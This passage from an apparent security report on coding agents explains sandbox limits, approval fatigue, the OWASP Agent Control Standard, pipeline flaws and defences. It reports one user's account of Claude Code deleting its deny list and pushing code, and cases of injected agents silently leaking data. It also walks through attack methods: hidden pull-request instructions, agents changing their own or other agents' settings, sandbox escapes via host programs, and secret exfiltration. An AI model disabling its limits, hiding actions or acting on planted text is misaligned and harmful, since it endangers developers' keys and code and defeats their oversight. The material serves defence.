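If only the network is limited, a script can still read the SSH key and copy it into a project file, which the developer may later push to GitHub. It can also write a program into a folder whose programs the computer runs at login. The program would then start outside the sandbox, with a normal network connection. Lee and colleagues found that the one agent that wrote outside the project without approval was vulnerable to this attack.

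With both limits, the script cannot access the valuable files or write anything outside the project, but the project's own code still needs a review.

Containers, such as those made with Docker, give a process its own view of the file system and network. They isolate a whole project well but take effort to set up and maintain. Operating systems also have built-in controls that can restrict a single process. One agent in *Takedown* used such a control to block all network access for shell commands, which is safe but stops the agent from downloading dependencies. Lee and colleagues recommend allowing access only to listed addresses as a more workable option.

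A sandbox restricts only the processes that run inside it. MCP tools in Codex and a built-in browser may run outside it and need their own limits. Sandboxes can have flaws that let a process escape, which is another reason to keep valuable keys off the machine where the agent works.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Asking the user for permission is the oldest safeguard in coding agents and the one that repeated use weakens most easily. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those approvals were probably correct, since most commands are harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many people click without reading. But someone who nearly always answers yes has little reason to study the next prompt. Habitually approving prompts without much thought is called approval fatigue.

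Invariant Labs found that Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and no longer watch individual actions. With that setting, the agent in the GitHub case could have read private repositories and published their contents without asking the user.

Sandboxing makes many permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic said in 2025 that sandboxing reduced them by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, a job that would otherwise produce 50 prompts would produce eight, few enough for a developer to read properly. Anthropic's staff may not work like other developers, and the figure measures interruptions, not prevented harm. A team can count its own prompts for a week before and after turning on a sandbox.

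An approval prompt should describe what the action will do, and the harness should work this out itself rather than rely on the model's explanation. A model that has misunderstood the job, or followed an attacker's text, will describe the action wrongly. If the agent tries to delete a database, the prompt should show the database's name, whether it is live and how many records it holds. A prompt about a file should show the file's real location after the harness has followed any links.

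The harness should also control when a tool needs the user's approval. One agent that Lee and colleagues studied let each add-on set whether its own tools needed approval. Seven of the ten most-installed add-ons that supplied tools ran them without asking. One of the seven was a web search tool from Microsoft, even though the agent's own tool for fetching web pages always needed approval.

Making an action reversible is better still, because a careless approval then does less harm. A team can keep database backups under an account that the agent can't use, or have the agent move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. Publishing private data can't be undone once an outsider has copied it, so approval prompts about publishing deserve the most attention.

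### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Each coding tool has its own way to insert checks like these, so a company that uses three tools may have to write the same rule three times. The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to provide a common method. Its backers, led by people from Zenity, launched it on 27 May 2026. In September, OWASP announced that the backers had donated the standard to OWASP's generative AI security project.

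The standard is built on hooks, which *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes as callbacks that the agent's host runs before an action. A hook passes details such as the tool, its arguments and earlier turns to a separate program, called a Guardian Agent, which returns a decision. Fogel works for Pillar Security, a founding contributor to the standard.

A draft of version 0.1.0 from Agent Control Standard gives five possible decisions:

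- allow the action
- deny it
- modify it, for example by removing part of an argument
- ask a person
- defer the decision

The draft defines 16 hooks for events such as the start of a session, a tool call, a write to memory and the launch of a subagent. Every compliant system must support a core set, including hooks before and after each tool call. It must also keep a running record of the session, with a checksum that reveals changes to earlier entries. The Guardian needs this history to apply a rule such as one repository per session.

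One optional part adds a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and MCP servers, which would let a Guardian detect a new or changed tool during a session. Another labels data with its source, as CaMeL does. The core record shows that a step took place but doesn't have to establish what the request contained, so a team that wants reliable evidence for an investigation also needs the optional audit part.

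The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* specifies where a check happens and how the Guardian replies. It describes portable policies enforced at runtime, but a team still has to decide what its policies are. On the workstation, for example, somebody has to write the rule that confines the agent to one folder. Fogel notes that each security vendor decides how to implement the controls. If a vendor's Guardian is itself a language model, an attacker may be able to mislead it too, so fixed rules are better wherever they can express the policy.

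Hooks can show the Guardian a command to install a package, but not necessarily what the package does once it starts. The sandbox and network limits still have to contain the running package.

Agent Control Standard's support for coding tools was unfinished at launch. According to its announcement, contributors were still extending the hooks to code generation, file edits and command execution in programming environments. A separate roadmap put off extending MCP to support denying and modifying calls until the third version. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has the same initials, so buyers should check which document a vendor means by "ACS".

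A buyer should therefore look beyond a claim of support and ask which hooks the tool provides, whether a denial blocks the call or only warns the model, and what happens when the Guardian doesn't respond. If the tool proceeds with the call anyway, an attacker who can crash or overload the Guardian can disable every rule it enforces.

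## Stopping an agent from gaining authority

A limit on a tool works only if the agent can't remove it or bypass it with someone else's authority. Agents have done both. On the example workstation, a rule confining the agent to one folder gives little protection if the agent can edit the file containing the rule or obtain a token with write access to 12 repositories.

Agent privilege escalation takes five forms, and a fix for one often leaves the others open:

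| Form | How authority grows | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credentials | The agent uses the developer's account for something an outsider wants | Azure DevOps, July 2026 |
| Changed settings | The agent edits the settings that restrict it | GitHub Copilot, 2025 |
| Raised instruction level | The harness presents an outsider's text as if the user or the maker had written it | Six coding agents, August 2026 |
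| Authority passed between agents | One agent loosens another's restrictions or gets it to act | GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, September 2025 |
| Sandbox to host | A program outside the sandbox runs something the agent wrote | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, July 2026 |

### Borrowing the developer's credentials

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, tracking work and running build pipelines. Microsoft also supplies an MCP server that lets an agent use the service. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, warns that the server, which has no account of its own, runs with the user's full permissions.

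In July 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security showed what an outsider could do with those permissions. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com, describes the attack:

1. A contributor with access to one project opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and hides instructions in its description. The web page doesn't display them, but the server returns them to the agent.
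2. A reviewer, who has access to many projects, asks a coding agent to review the pull request.
3. The agent approves the pull request, starts a release pipeline in a project that the contributor can't use, and opens a confidential wiki page.
4. The agent posts the contents of the page as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor can read them. It doesn't mention any of this in its summary to the reviewer.

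Manifold confirmed the attack with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Azure DevOps allowed every call because the reviewer had permission for each one, just as Tymshare's operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing file.

Microsoft had already added a defence called spotlighting, which puts markers around untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, but had applied it only to pipeline output and wiki pages, not to pull request descriptions. Extending it to descriptions would close this gap, although the defence would still depend on the model not following instructions inside the markers. Microsoft had acknowledged the report but had not released a fix when *Invisible Ink* appeared on 22 July, so a team that uses the server should check for an update and restrict the server whether or not there is one.

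Even without a fix, administrators can limit the server to certain areas of Azure DevOps, according to Defra, so a review agent could run without access to wikis and pipelines. Secure.com also recommends a token that works only for the project under review. Either restriction would have blocked much of the attack, but neither would have stopped the agent from approving the pull request. To prevent that, the agent needs an account that can comment on changes but can't approve them.

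### Changing the agent's own settings

An agent that can edit project files can often edit the files that control it. The best-known case is CVE-2025-53773 in GitHub Copilot, which security researcher Johann Rehberger describes in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. In mid-2025, Copilot could write to files in an open project without asking, and it saved the changes immediately. One of those files could hold an experimental setting, included in the ordinary release, that turned off every approval prompt.

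Text planted in a source file, web page or issue could lead Copilot to turn the setting on. Copilot then immediately stopped asking for approval, and the same text could make it run a shell command. Rehberger demonstrated this on Windows and macOS.

He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August security updates. At least two other researchers had found it independently, which suggests it wasn't hard to find. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives it a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 as affected before release 17.14.12. The day after Microsoft published the flaw, the US government's cybersecurity agency recorded no known exploitation.

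Ari Marzouk, who found the IDEsaster flaws, announced in November that he had bypassed the first fix. Intruder, a security company, includes his post in its record of the flaw. Microsoft fixed the bypass separately as CVE-2025-64660, so developers need both updates. The second fix dates to 20 November, according to stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

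Protecting one setting is rarely enough. Rehberger also told Microsoft that an agent could cause code to run by changing either the files that define automatic tasks or the lists of MCP servers.

An agent can also expand its own permissions without an attacker. *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, by a user writing as lpci, describes an agent that removed the user's deny list, which blocked certain actions, pushed code to two repositories and then offered to restore the original settings. The deny list was an ordinary file that the agent could change with the same tool it used for source code. This is one user's account, but it's useful because the agent seems to have been trying to finish its task.

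### Text that rises in instruction level

The harness controls where each piece of text goes in the model's context, so it can give an outsider's words more authority even if no one deceives the model about who wrote them. He and colleagues call this instruction privilege escalation, which occurs when the harness presents text at a higher instruction level than the one at which the text first entered. If the levels are ranked tool < user < system, a sentence that enters as tool output and later appears in a user message has escalated, whether or not any harm follows.

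This definition excludes a closely related problem. When Claude Code loads a stranger's CLAUDE.md file, the text enters at the user level and stays there, so its authority never increases. The text still has more influence than its source justifies, so defenders should treat this case as an escalation too.

The cause is that the harness loses the text's provenance when it rebuilds context. Handing work to a subagent shows how this happens:

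1. The main agent reads a file in a stranger's repository. The text enters at the tool level.
2. The main agent includes an instruction from the file in a task for a subagent.
3. The harness creates a new context for the subagent and inserts the task as a user message.
4. The subagent receives what looks like a request from the developer, with no record that part of it came from the file.

Some harnesses also let an agent save a long-running goal or schedule a task, and later send the saved text back as a user message. By then, the original file may be gone from the conversation, which makes the attack harder to trace. Text can gain even more authority if it ends up in a custom subagent's standing instructions, because the harness loads those at the system level in later sessions.

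He and colleagues illustrate the effect with Codex running GPT-5.5 and a server program that contained an obvious backdoor. When the main agent read a project file containing a request to start the server, it inspected the program and refused. When a subagent received the same request as a user message, it started the server.

They then tested six coding agents on 13 harmful goals, including stealing a service key, deleting a database and giving an attacker lasting remote access. Every attack began in ordinary repository files, and the harmful code was in readable Python. For comparison, they tried three existing attacks that left the text at the tool level. The table gives the results with no permission review, using the best of the three existing attacks for each agent:

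| Coding agent and model | Goals achieved at the tool level | Goals achieved after rising to the user level | Share of attempts that succeeded after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
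| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

The last column covers every attempt, including those in which the text never gained authority. The researchers allowed up to 10 attempts per goal, so 13 of 13 doesn't mean that the attack always worked. Claude Code's figures correspond to 13 successes in 41 attempts. In the other 28, the main agent didn't pass the instruction to the subagent. Whenever the main agent did pass it on, the attack succeeded.

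In the large test, the new attacks differed from the three existing ones in wording as well as instruction level. The backdoor example is better evidence for the cause because the request was the same both times, but it is only one case. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may refuse more of these requests but can't recover a source that the harness has deleted.

At the system level, attacks succeeded more often when the harmful behaviour was hidden from the model. When the custom subagent's instructions stated the harmful behaviour openly, Claude Code achieved none of the 13 goals and the other five agents achieved between 7 and 13. When the harmful code was in a separate file, all six agents achieved every goal.

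Automatic permission review, in which a second model judges each action, did not reliably stop these attacks because that model relies on the same labels to work out what the user wanted.

He and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection, which leaves text at its original level of authority. But in their attack the main agent must follow an outsider's text before it delegates anything, so under this report's definitions an investigator should record both an injection and an escalation.

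### Passing authority between agents

Developers often run two coding agents on the same project to compare their work or have one review the other's code. In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Rehberger showed that a compromised agent could rewrite the other's configuration to give it more freedom. The second agent can then do the same for the first.

Willison (2025) pointed out that by September 2025 sensible agents could no longer change their own settings, but that one agent could change another's when several ran together. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, March 2026) reported that the technique still worked even as agents got better at protecting themselves. A product that guards only its own settings may treat a competitor's settings file as an ordinary project file. The developer therefore has to stop every agent on the machine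 from changing any agent's settings, including those of agents the developer no longer uses.

An agent can also gain authority by asking a more powerful agent to act for it, without changing any file. ServiceNow, a platform for managing business workflows, lets its Now Assist agents find one another and share work. AppOmni, a security company, found that planted text could lead a harmless agent to recruit a more powerful one. AppOmni told The Hacker News (2025) that the agents act with the privileges of the user who started the conversation, not those of the person who planted the text. ServiceNow said that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk.

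Customers therefore have to make the change themselves. AppOmni recommends supervising agents as they act, turning off settings that let them override supervision, and keeping agents with different duties apart. Teams of coding agents need similar separation. For example, a subagent that reads public issues shouldn't be able to call one that can deploy software.

### Crossing from the sandbox to the host

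A sandbox restricts the processes inside it, but those processes can write files. If a program outside the sandbox later runs one of these files, the agent's code runs with the developer's full permissions. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings of this general kind from Pillar Security, in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity.

In one case, a program changed by an agent ran outside the agent's sandbox, even though the agent had followed every rule. Python projects often contain a virtual environment, a folder with its own copy of Python and the packages the project needs. Cursor let its sandboxed agent write there because the folder was part of the project. Cursor's Python extension ran outside the sandbox, and when it searched for copies of Python to use, it ran the one the agent had changed.

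Cohen and colleagues group their findings under four weaknesses:

| Weakness | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allows everything that isn't on a list of banned operations | Antigravity's sandbox on macOS left some features of the operating system within reach | Google considered it hard to exploit |
| Project files can run code on the host | Cursor's Python extension ran a changed copy of Python | Fixed |
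| The harness trusts a command by its name | Codex CLI allowed a Git command that looked read-only but could have side effects | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| A powerful local service accepts requests from the sandbox | Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach Docker, which acted outside their sandboxes | Fixed |

The other three findings also involved project files. Two were in Cursor, which fixed them in version 3.0.0. The third was in Antigravity, where the agent could write a task that the editor later ran automatically.

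The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors had issued patches, while Google downgraded its two findings, both in Antigravity. Google did so because an attack would require social engineering or a developer who trusts a repository containing planted instructions. That reasoning is weak for anyone who opens unfamiliar code, because the developer at the example workstation would trust such a repository on an ordinary day.

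Pillar sells a product that monitors such handoffs, but the patches and public advisories from the vendors support its findings.

A dangerous file can also come with a repository rather than being written by the agent. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that could let a received repository's Git configuration run commands through seven coding agents. Four were unpatched when the article appeared in September. A developer can reduce both risks by opening an unfamiliar project only in a container or virtual machine that holds the editor, its extensions and the agent, with no real keys inside. Any program that runs a bad file is then isolated along with the agent.

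### How an allow rule outlasts the approval

An approval prompt can give an agent more authority than the user intended. Claude Code and Codex CLI can store an allow rule when the user approves a command, which reduces approval fatigue. The harness then runs any matching command without asking, whatever its purpose, even though the user saw only the first one.

Suppose the agent on the example workstation wants to download a list of packages from the project's documentation site. The developer could store a rule that allows any command beginning with the name of the download program, or a rule that allows a plain download from that one address. The two rules treat later commands very differently:

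| Later command | Rule for any download command | Rule for one address |
|---|---|---|
| Download the same list again | Runs | Runs |
| Download a program from an unknown site | Runs | Asks the developer |
| Send the settings file to an outside address | Runs, if the download program can also upload | Asks the developer |
| Download a file in a different project next month | Runs, if the rule applies everywhere | Asks, unless the address is the same |

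Many download programs can also send files, so the broad rule lets an agent steal files as well as download them. Both rules are safe for the original request, and they differ only when the agent does something else. The narrow rule still allows downloads from the site if its content later changes, and it works only if the harness checks the whole command.

According to Anthropic figures cited in *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up at least one allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. The figure doesn't show how broad those rules were. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that text in a repository can influence which permissions an agent requests, so a user may approve a far broader rule than the job needs.

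A harness can make this less likely by writing the proposed rule itself, from the exact command, and showing the developer a few other commands that the rule would allow. Rules should apply to one project and expire when the session ends unless the developer chooses otherwise. Developers should delete any stored rules that name only a program. Microsoft (2026) advises organisations to turn off the "Allow all" option for MCP connections and enable only the tools that an agent needs.

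### Which defences have evidence behind them

Researchers have documented these attacks in much more detail than the defences against them. Some of the defences below are ordinary security practice that nobody in the cases above has rerun the attack against, and others have test results from a different setting:

| Defence | Forms it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for the agent | Borrowed credentials | Follows from the diagnosis |
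| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Borrowed credentials, authority passed between agents | Secure.com recommends narrow tokens for the Azure DevOps flaw but reports no test |
| Authorisation at each action | Borrowed credentials, authority passed between agents | CaMeL tested checks on each tool call, but on office tasks |
| Settings the agent can't write | Changed settings, authority passed between agents | Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw, but Marzouk bypassed the first fix |
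| Provenance kept through delegation | Raised instruction level | Follows from the diagnosis; He and colleagues tested no repair |
| Host programs under the agent's restrictions | Sandbox to host | Pillar recommends it but reports no test |

An untested defence can still be a good choice. If GitHub issues a token for one repository, GitHub's own servers reject requests for the others, however the model behaves. It is unclear whether a team can keep its tokens narrow in daily work, and whether an attacker can do serious harm with the access a narrow token still allows. Provenance tracking is less certain, because the model has to act sensibly on the labels it receives.

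### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

An agent with its own account can have fewer rights than the developer it works for. In the Azure DevOps case, a review account with access to only one project could not have started the pipeline in the other. An administrator could also have used the service's logs to see which actions came from the agent, and could have disabled its account without locking out the reviewer. A separate account doesn't reduce the agent's rights if someone saves time by copying the developer's permissions to it.

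Credentials for that account should cover as little as possible for as short a time as possible. One way to compare them is to multiply the number of repositories a token can reach by the number of hours it works. If the GitHub token on the example workstation lasts 90 days, the calculation is:

- current token: 12 repositories × 90 days × 24 hours = 25,920 repository-hours
- narrow token: 1 repository × 1 hour = 1 repository-hour

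Even if the developer needed a new narrow token for every hour of an eight-hour day, on 60 working days, the total would be only 480 repository-hours, or about 2% of the current exposure.

A short token lifetime helps most when somebody steals the token and tries to use it later. It does little against an injection that takes effect while the token is valid, since an agent can push malicious code in seconds. Limiting the token to one repository helps in both cases. The calculation also leaves out the token's permissions. A token that can only read code is much safer than one that can write, even if both give access to the same repository for the same hour.

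Setting up the project needs no write token. If the developer later asks the agent to push a fix, the program that makes approved pushes can request a one-hour token for that repository. The developer has to choose the repository, because if the agent could request a token for any repository, an attacker who influenced the request would bring back the 12-repository problem.

Short-lived tokens take some effort to set up, and a token that expires during a long job will interrupt it. The program that issues the tokens also becomes a valuable target because it holds the authority that the agent no longer has, so it should be simple and accept only a few kinds of request. Automated pipelines need similar limits, but they often run with no developer present to choose the repository.

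### Checking authority at each action

Logging in proves who the user is, but it doesn't show that the user wants a particular action. A harness can check this separately each time the agent requests something important. The check should consider four facts:

- which agent is making the request
- which job the developer gave it
- what the action would change
- whose text led to the request, if the harness knows

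The second and third facts would have been enough to stop the Azure DevOps attack. The reviewer had asked for a review of a pull request in one project, so starting a release pipeline in another was outside the job. With the fourth fact, the harness could have applied a stricter rule and allowed the action only if both the reviewer and the contributor had permission. The contributor had no rights in the other project, so this rule would have blocked the action even if the reviewer had described the job vaguely.

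That rule addresses the confused deputy problem, because the agent can no longer use one person's authority to satisfy another's request. It would be too strict for some jobs, such as when a senior developer legitimately asks an agent to apply a contributor's suggestion to code that the contributor can't edit. In such cases, the harness can prompt the developer about that one action and show whose suggestion it was.

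The check also has to cover the entire command. Codex CLI's Git flaw arose because the tool let commands skip approval if their names looked read-only. Cohen and colleagues recommend a policy that accounts for each command's arguments and possible side effects. This is difficult for commands with many options, so a short list of exact commands is easier to get right than a long list of program names.

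When one agent calls another, the second should also check the request against the original job. Otherwise, the only information it has is that the request came from another agent in the same system. A subagent should also have only the tools and credentials it needs for its part of the job. If a subagent that summarises issues has no GitHub token, a prompt injection that takes control of it can't make it push code.

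### Keeping settings out of the agent's reach

The developer should store an agent's permission settings outside the project folder, in a place that the agent's processes can't write to. The operating system then stops the agent from changing them, however the agent interprets its instructions. The harness should ignore any permission setting in the project folder that would give the agent more freedom, but it can safely accept one that gives the agent less.

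Other configuration, including editor tasks, Git settings and instructions for agents, has to stay with the project because teams share it. A list of protected file names will probably miss some files that need protection. In one of Pillar's Cursor findings, the sandbox protected Git's folder by its usual name, but Git lets a project keep the same data in a folder with a different name. Tymshare had the same problem with its growing list of sensitive files.

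A developer can compensate by treating the whole folder as untrusted after the agent has worked on it. On the example workstation, the developer would review changes to configuration files before opening the project in an editor outside the sandbox. A normal Git comparison won't show changes to Git's own settings, so it's safer to move only the reviewed source files into a clean copy of the repository.

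Rehberger would prefer that a person approve every change before the agent saves it. This would have stopped the Copilot attack if the person had noticed the new setting, but a coding agent edits files constantly, so the person could easily miss the important change. Requiring approval only for configuration changes is more practical. Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes anything that the host might run automatically.

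### Keeping provenance when agents delegate

The diagnosis by He and colleagues suggests that when the main agent delegates work, the harness should copy the developer's original request into the subagent's context as a user message. The harness should add the main agent's task description separately, with a label showing that a model wrote it and which files the model had read. The subagent could then compare the task with the developer's request. Saved goals and scheduled tasks need the same labels, and a new custom subagent shouldn't receive system-level instructions until the developer has read them.

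Strict labelling has the same weakness here as for tool calls. Nearly every task would soon count as untrusted, and a subagent trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text might then refuse to do anything.

The harness can avoid this by using the labels only for actions that have effects outside the sandbox. Before the subagent pushes code, sends data or uses a credential, the harness checks the action against the developer's own words and ignores any approval that appears only in text from a model or a file. In the backdoor example, the harness would have found no request to open the machine to remote commands, and it could have asked the developer before starting the server.

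## Securing build pipelines and plugins

Several of the defences above end with the harness asking the developer, but in a build pipeline there is often nobody to ask. A pipeline is a set of jobs that a code-hosting service runs automatically, for example to test a proposed change or publish a release. GitHub's version is GitHub Actions, where a workflow file in the repository defines the jobs and the events that start them. Some teams now put a coding agent in such a workflow to review pull requests or sort issues.

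### Why a pipeline agent is more exposed

In a pipeline, an attacker can start the agent by posting malicious text, because GitHub can run a workflow whenever somebody opens a pull request, files an issue or writes a comment. The security researcher Aonan Guan explains this in an April 2026 post, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces. On the example workstation, an attacker who plants text in an issue has to wait until the developer sends the agent there.

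A workflow can check who triggered it, but the check may have gaps. GMO Flatt Security found that Claude Code's GitHub Action, a ready-made component for running Claude Code in a workflow, treated any GitHub App as having write permission. A GitHub App is an automated account that anyone can create. A stranger could install one on their own repository and use it to open an issue in somebody else's. One mode of the action also checked that the requester was human, but another didn't at the time.

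The agent in a pipeline may also hold more powerful credentials than the job needs. It usually needs an API key to reach a model, and the same job may have a repository token or the credentials for publishing a release. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from an outsider's copy of the repository. Some projects override that default, and it doesn't protect workflows triggered by a new issue.

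Pipeline agents also lack supervision. A developer at a workstation might notice a strange command and stop it, but a pipeline agent usually finishes before anyone looks at the log. The vendors' own pipelines had these problems too. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the security firm Novee found critical flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by testing the vendors' own repositories, which ran the default configurations.

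### Comment and Control

Guan called his attack Comment and Control because it uses GitHub both to deliver instructions and to retrieve stolen keys. The attacker puts the instructions in a pull request or issue and collects the keys from a comment, a log or a commit, without needing a server. Guan first found the attack in Anthropic's code-review agent, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to confirm it in Google's and GitHub's agents.

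| Agent | What the outsider controlled | Boundary that failed | Severity | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request's title | The harness put the title straight into the prompt, and shell commands inherited all the job's secrets | 9.4 out of 10 | Anthropic blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | The agent could post publicly from a job that held a key | Guan gives no score | Google paid a bounty; Guan reports no fix |
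| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue that a maintainer then assigned to the agent | The filter removed secrets from the shell but not from neighbouring processes | Guan gives no score | GitHub called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

Copilot is the most instructive case because GitHub had added three protections that don't depend on the model. One removed secrets from the shell's environment, but the shell could still inspect other processes that had them. A scanner searched each commit for GitHub tokens but missed them because the agent had encoded the text. A firewall allowed connections only to approved sites, but these had to include GitHub. All three protections left secrets on the machine where the agent was reading untrusted text.

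Anthropic's fix has a similar weakness. It blocked the command that Guan had used to list running processes, but he points out that another common command reveals the same information. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a related gap in Claude Code's GitHub Action. The action removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool lacked that protection and could read the model's API key from a system file. Guan recommends allowing only the few tools a job needs, so that the team doesn't have to think of every way to get a key.

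Anthropic told Guan that its review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", so a team should run the action only on pull requests from people it trusts.

A team may not hear about flaws like these through its usual channels. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier for Guan's findings. A scanner that compares installed versions with public CVE records would therefore not have flagged these flaws.

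### An approved website that could carry secrets out

CVE-2026-54316 was a flaw in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could open certain sites without asking, including all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, this approval extended to pages in an attacker's repository.

An agent can send information out by fetching a web page. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. The advisory text in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594* describes how injected text could direct Claude Code to fetch particular files from the attacker's repository, so that the attacker could recover a secret from the download counts. Claude Code made these requests without a permission prompt, even if the workflow had restricted which tools the agent could use. The attack involves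 prompt injection, misuse of a permitted tool and, if the secret had entered the model's context, a prompt leak.

The boundary that failed was an allow rule that named a website when only some of its pages deserved trust.

OSV rates the flaw 6.0 (medium) under version 4 of CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity scale, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* rates it 9.1 (critical) under version 3.1. The lower score assumes that the attack requires particular conditions and some user involvement. In a pipeline that strangers can trigger, no user has to be involved, so a team running Claude Code there should treat the flaw as more urgent than a medium rating suggests.

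Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. Installations that update automatically already have the fix, but a workflow that specifies an older version will keep running that version until somebody edits the workflow file.

### A project folder that the agent trusted automatically

CVE-2026-12537 let an outsider run code in Gemini CLI without manipulating the model. Gemini CLI can load settings from the project folder, but it is supposed to do so only if the folder passes a trust check. According to Google's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, earlier versions automatically trusted the folder in headless mode, which runs without a user present.

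An outsider therefore only had to get a malicious settings file into a folder that the pipeline opened, for example through a pull request. Novee, one of the flaw's two reporters, said this ran commands on the host "before the agent’s sandbox even initialized" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). The attack escalated privileges without prompt injection, and neither a model more resistant to injection nor a stronger sandbox would have prevented it.

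The same advisory covered a second weakness. Aikido reports that when a workflow ran Gemini CLI in its automatic-approval mode, the agent could bypass a detailed list of permitted tools and run shell commands that the team had meant to exclude. An attacker could exploit this weakness through injected text.

Google rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible severity score, in its April advisory (OSV, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 10.0 under version 4 of the severity scale and 7.8 under version 3 (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-12537*, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency had recorded no exploitation by 24 June (MITRE, *CVE-2026-12537*).

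The flaw is fixed in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub Action. These versions no longer trust folders automatically in headless mode, so some teams have to configure trust themselves before their workflows run again. That configuration deserves careful review, because marking every folder as trusted to get a broken build working will bring the flaw back for any workflow that opens strangers' code.

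A compromised pipeline can also give an attacker access to systems outside the repository. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack that began with a public issue and combined a leaked credentials file with a broken tool list in the Gemini action. The attack ended with Editor access to a Google Cloud project, which allows changes to most of the project's contents.

### Project settings that took effect before the user agreed

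On a workstation, a user is present to answer when the tool prompts them to trust a folder, but this protects them only if the tool waits for the answer. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found that Claude Code sometimes proceeded without waiting.

CVE-2025-59536 let a repository make Claude Code run commands before the user could read the warning, as Intelligibberish's *Clone a Repo, Lose Your API Keys* (2026) explains. The repository's own settings could both declare and approve MCP servers, which start by running a command. The flaw had a severity score of 8.7, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111 in autumn 2025.

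According to Machine Herald (2026), Check Point reported on 21 July 2025 that a project's hooks, commands that Claude Code runs at set moments, could execute an attacker's code. Anthropic deployed a fix on 26 August, but it left another setting that could start a program, and on 3 September Check Point reported this as a new way around the user's consent.

CVE-2026-21852 let attackers steal a developer's API key through a repository. The repository could change the address to which Claude Code sent its model requests, and every request carried the full key, so an attacker who controlled the address received it. With the key, the attacker could also reach files in the team's shared workspace. Vulners' *Claude Code security vulnerabilities* describes a leak in versions earlier than 2.0.65 that occurred before the user confirmed trust, so developers need at least version 2.0.65.

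Both flaws are privilege escalations because they let a repository's author gain authority that the user had not yet granted. The key theft isn't a prompt leak, because the model never received the key.

Until the user answers the trust prompt, a harness should load nothing from a project except what it needs to display that prompt. Some settings shouldn't come from a project even afterwards. For example, a team has little reason to let a downloaded repository choose where the team's API keys are sent. The harness should also ask again when an update changes a setting that can run a command, because the user accepted only the earlier version.

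### Pinned plugins whose code could change

A plugin adds tools, instructions or commands to a coding agent and usually runs with the developer's permissions. Marketplaces try to make plugins safer by reviewing one version and pinning it by its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. If the plugin's owner later adds something malicious, users should still receive the reviewed snapshot.

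*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, showed that four major coding agents requested a plugin's pinned snapshot but didn't check that they had received it. It explains that a Git branch can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash, and that Git may use the branch when the two conflict. A plugin's owner could use such a branch to deliver different code while the agent reported that it had installed the pinned version. In Gemini CLI's variant, the agent fetched the correct snapshot and then switched to another branch.

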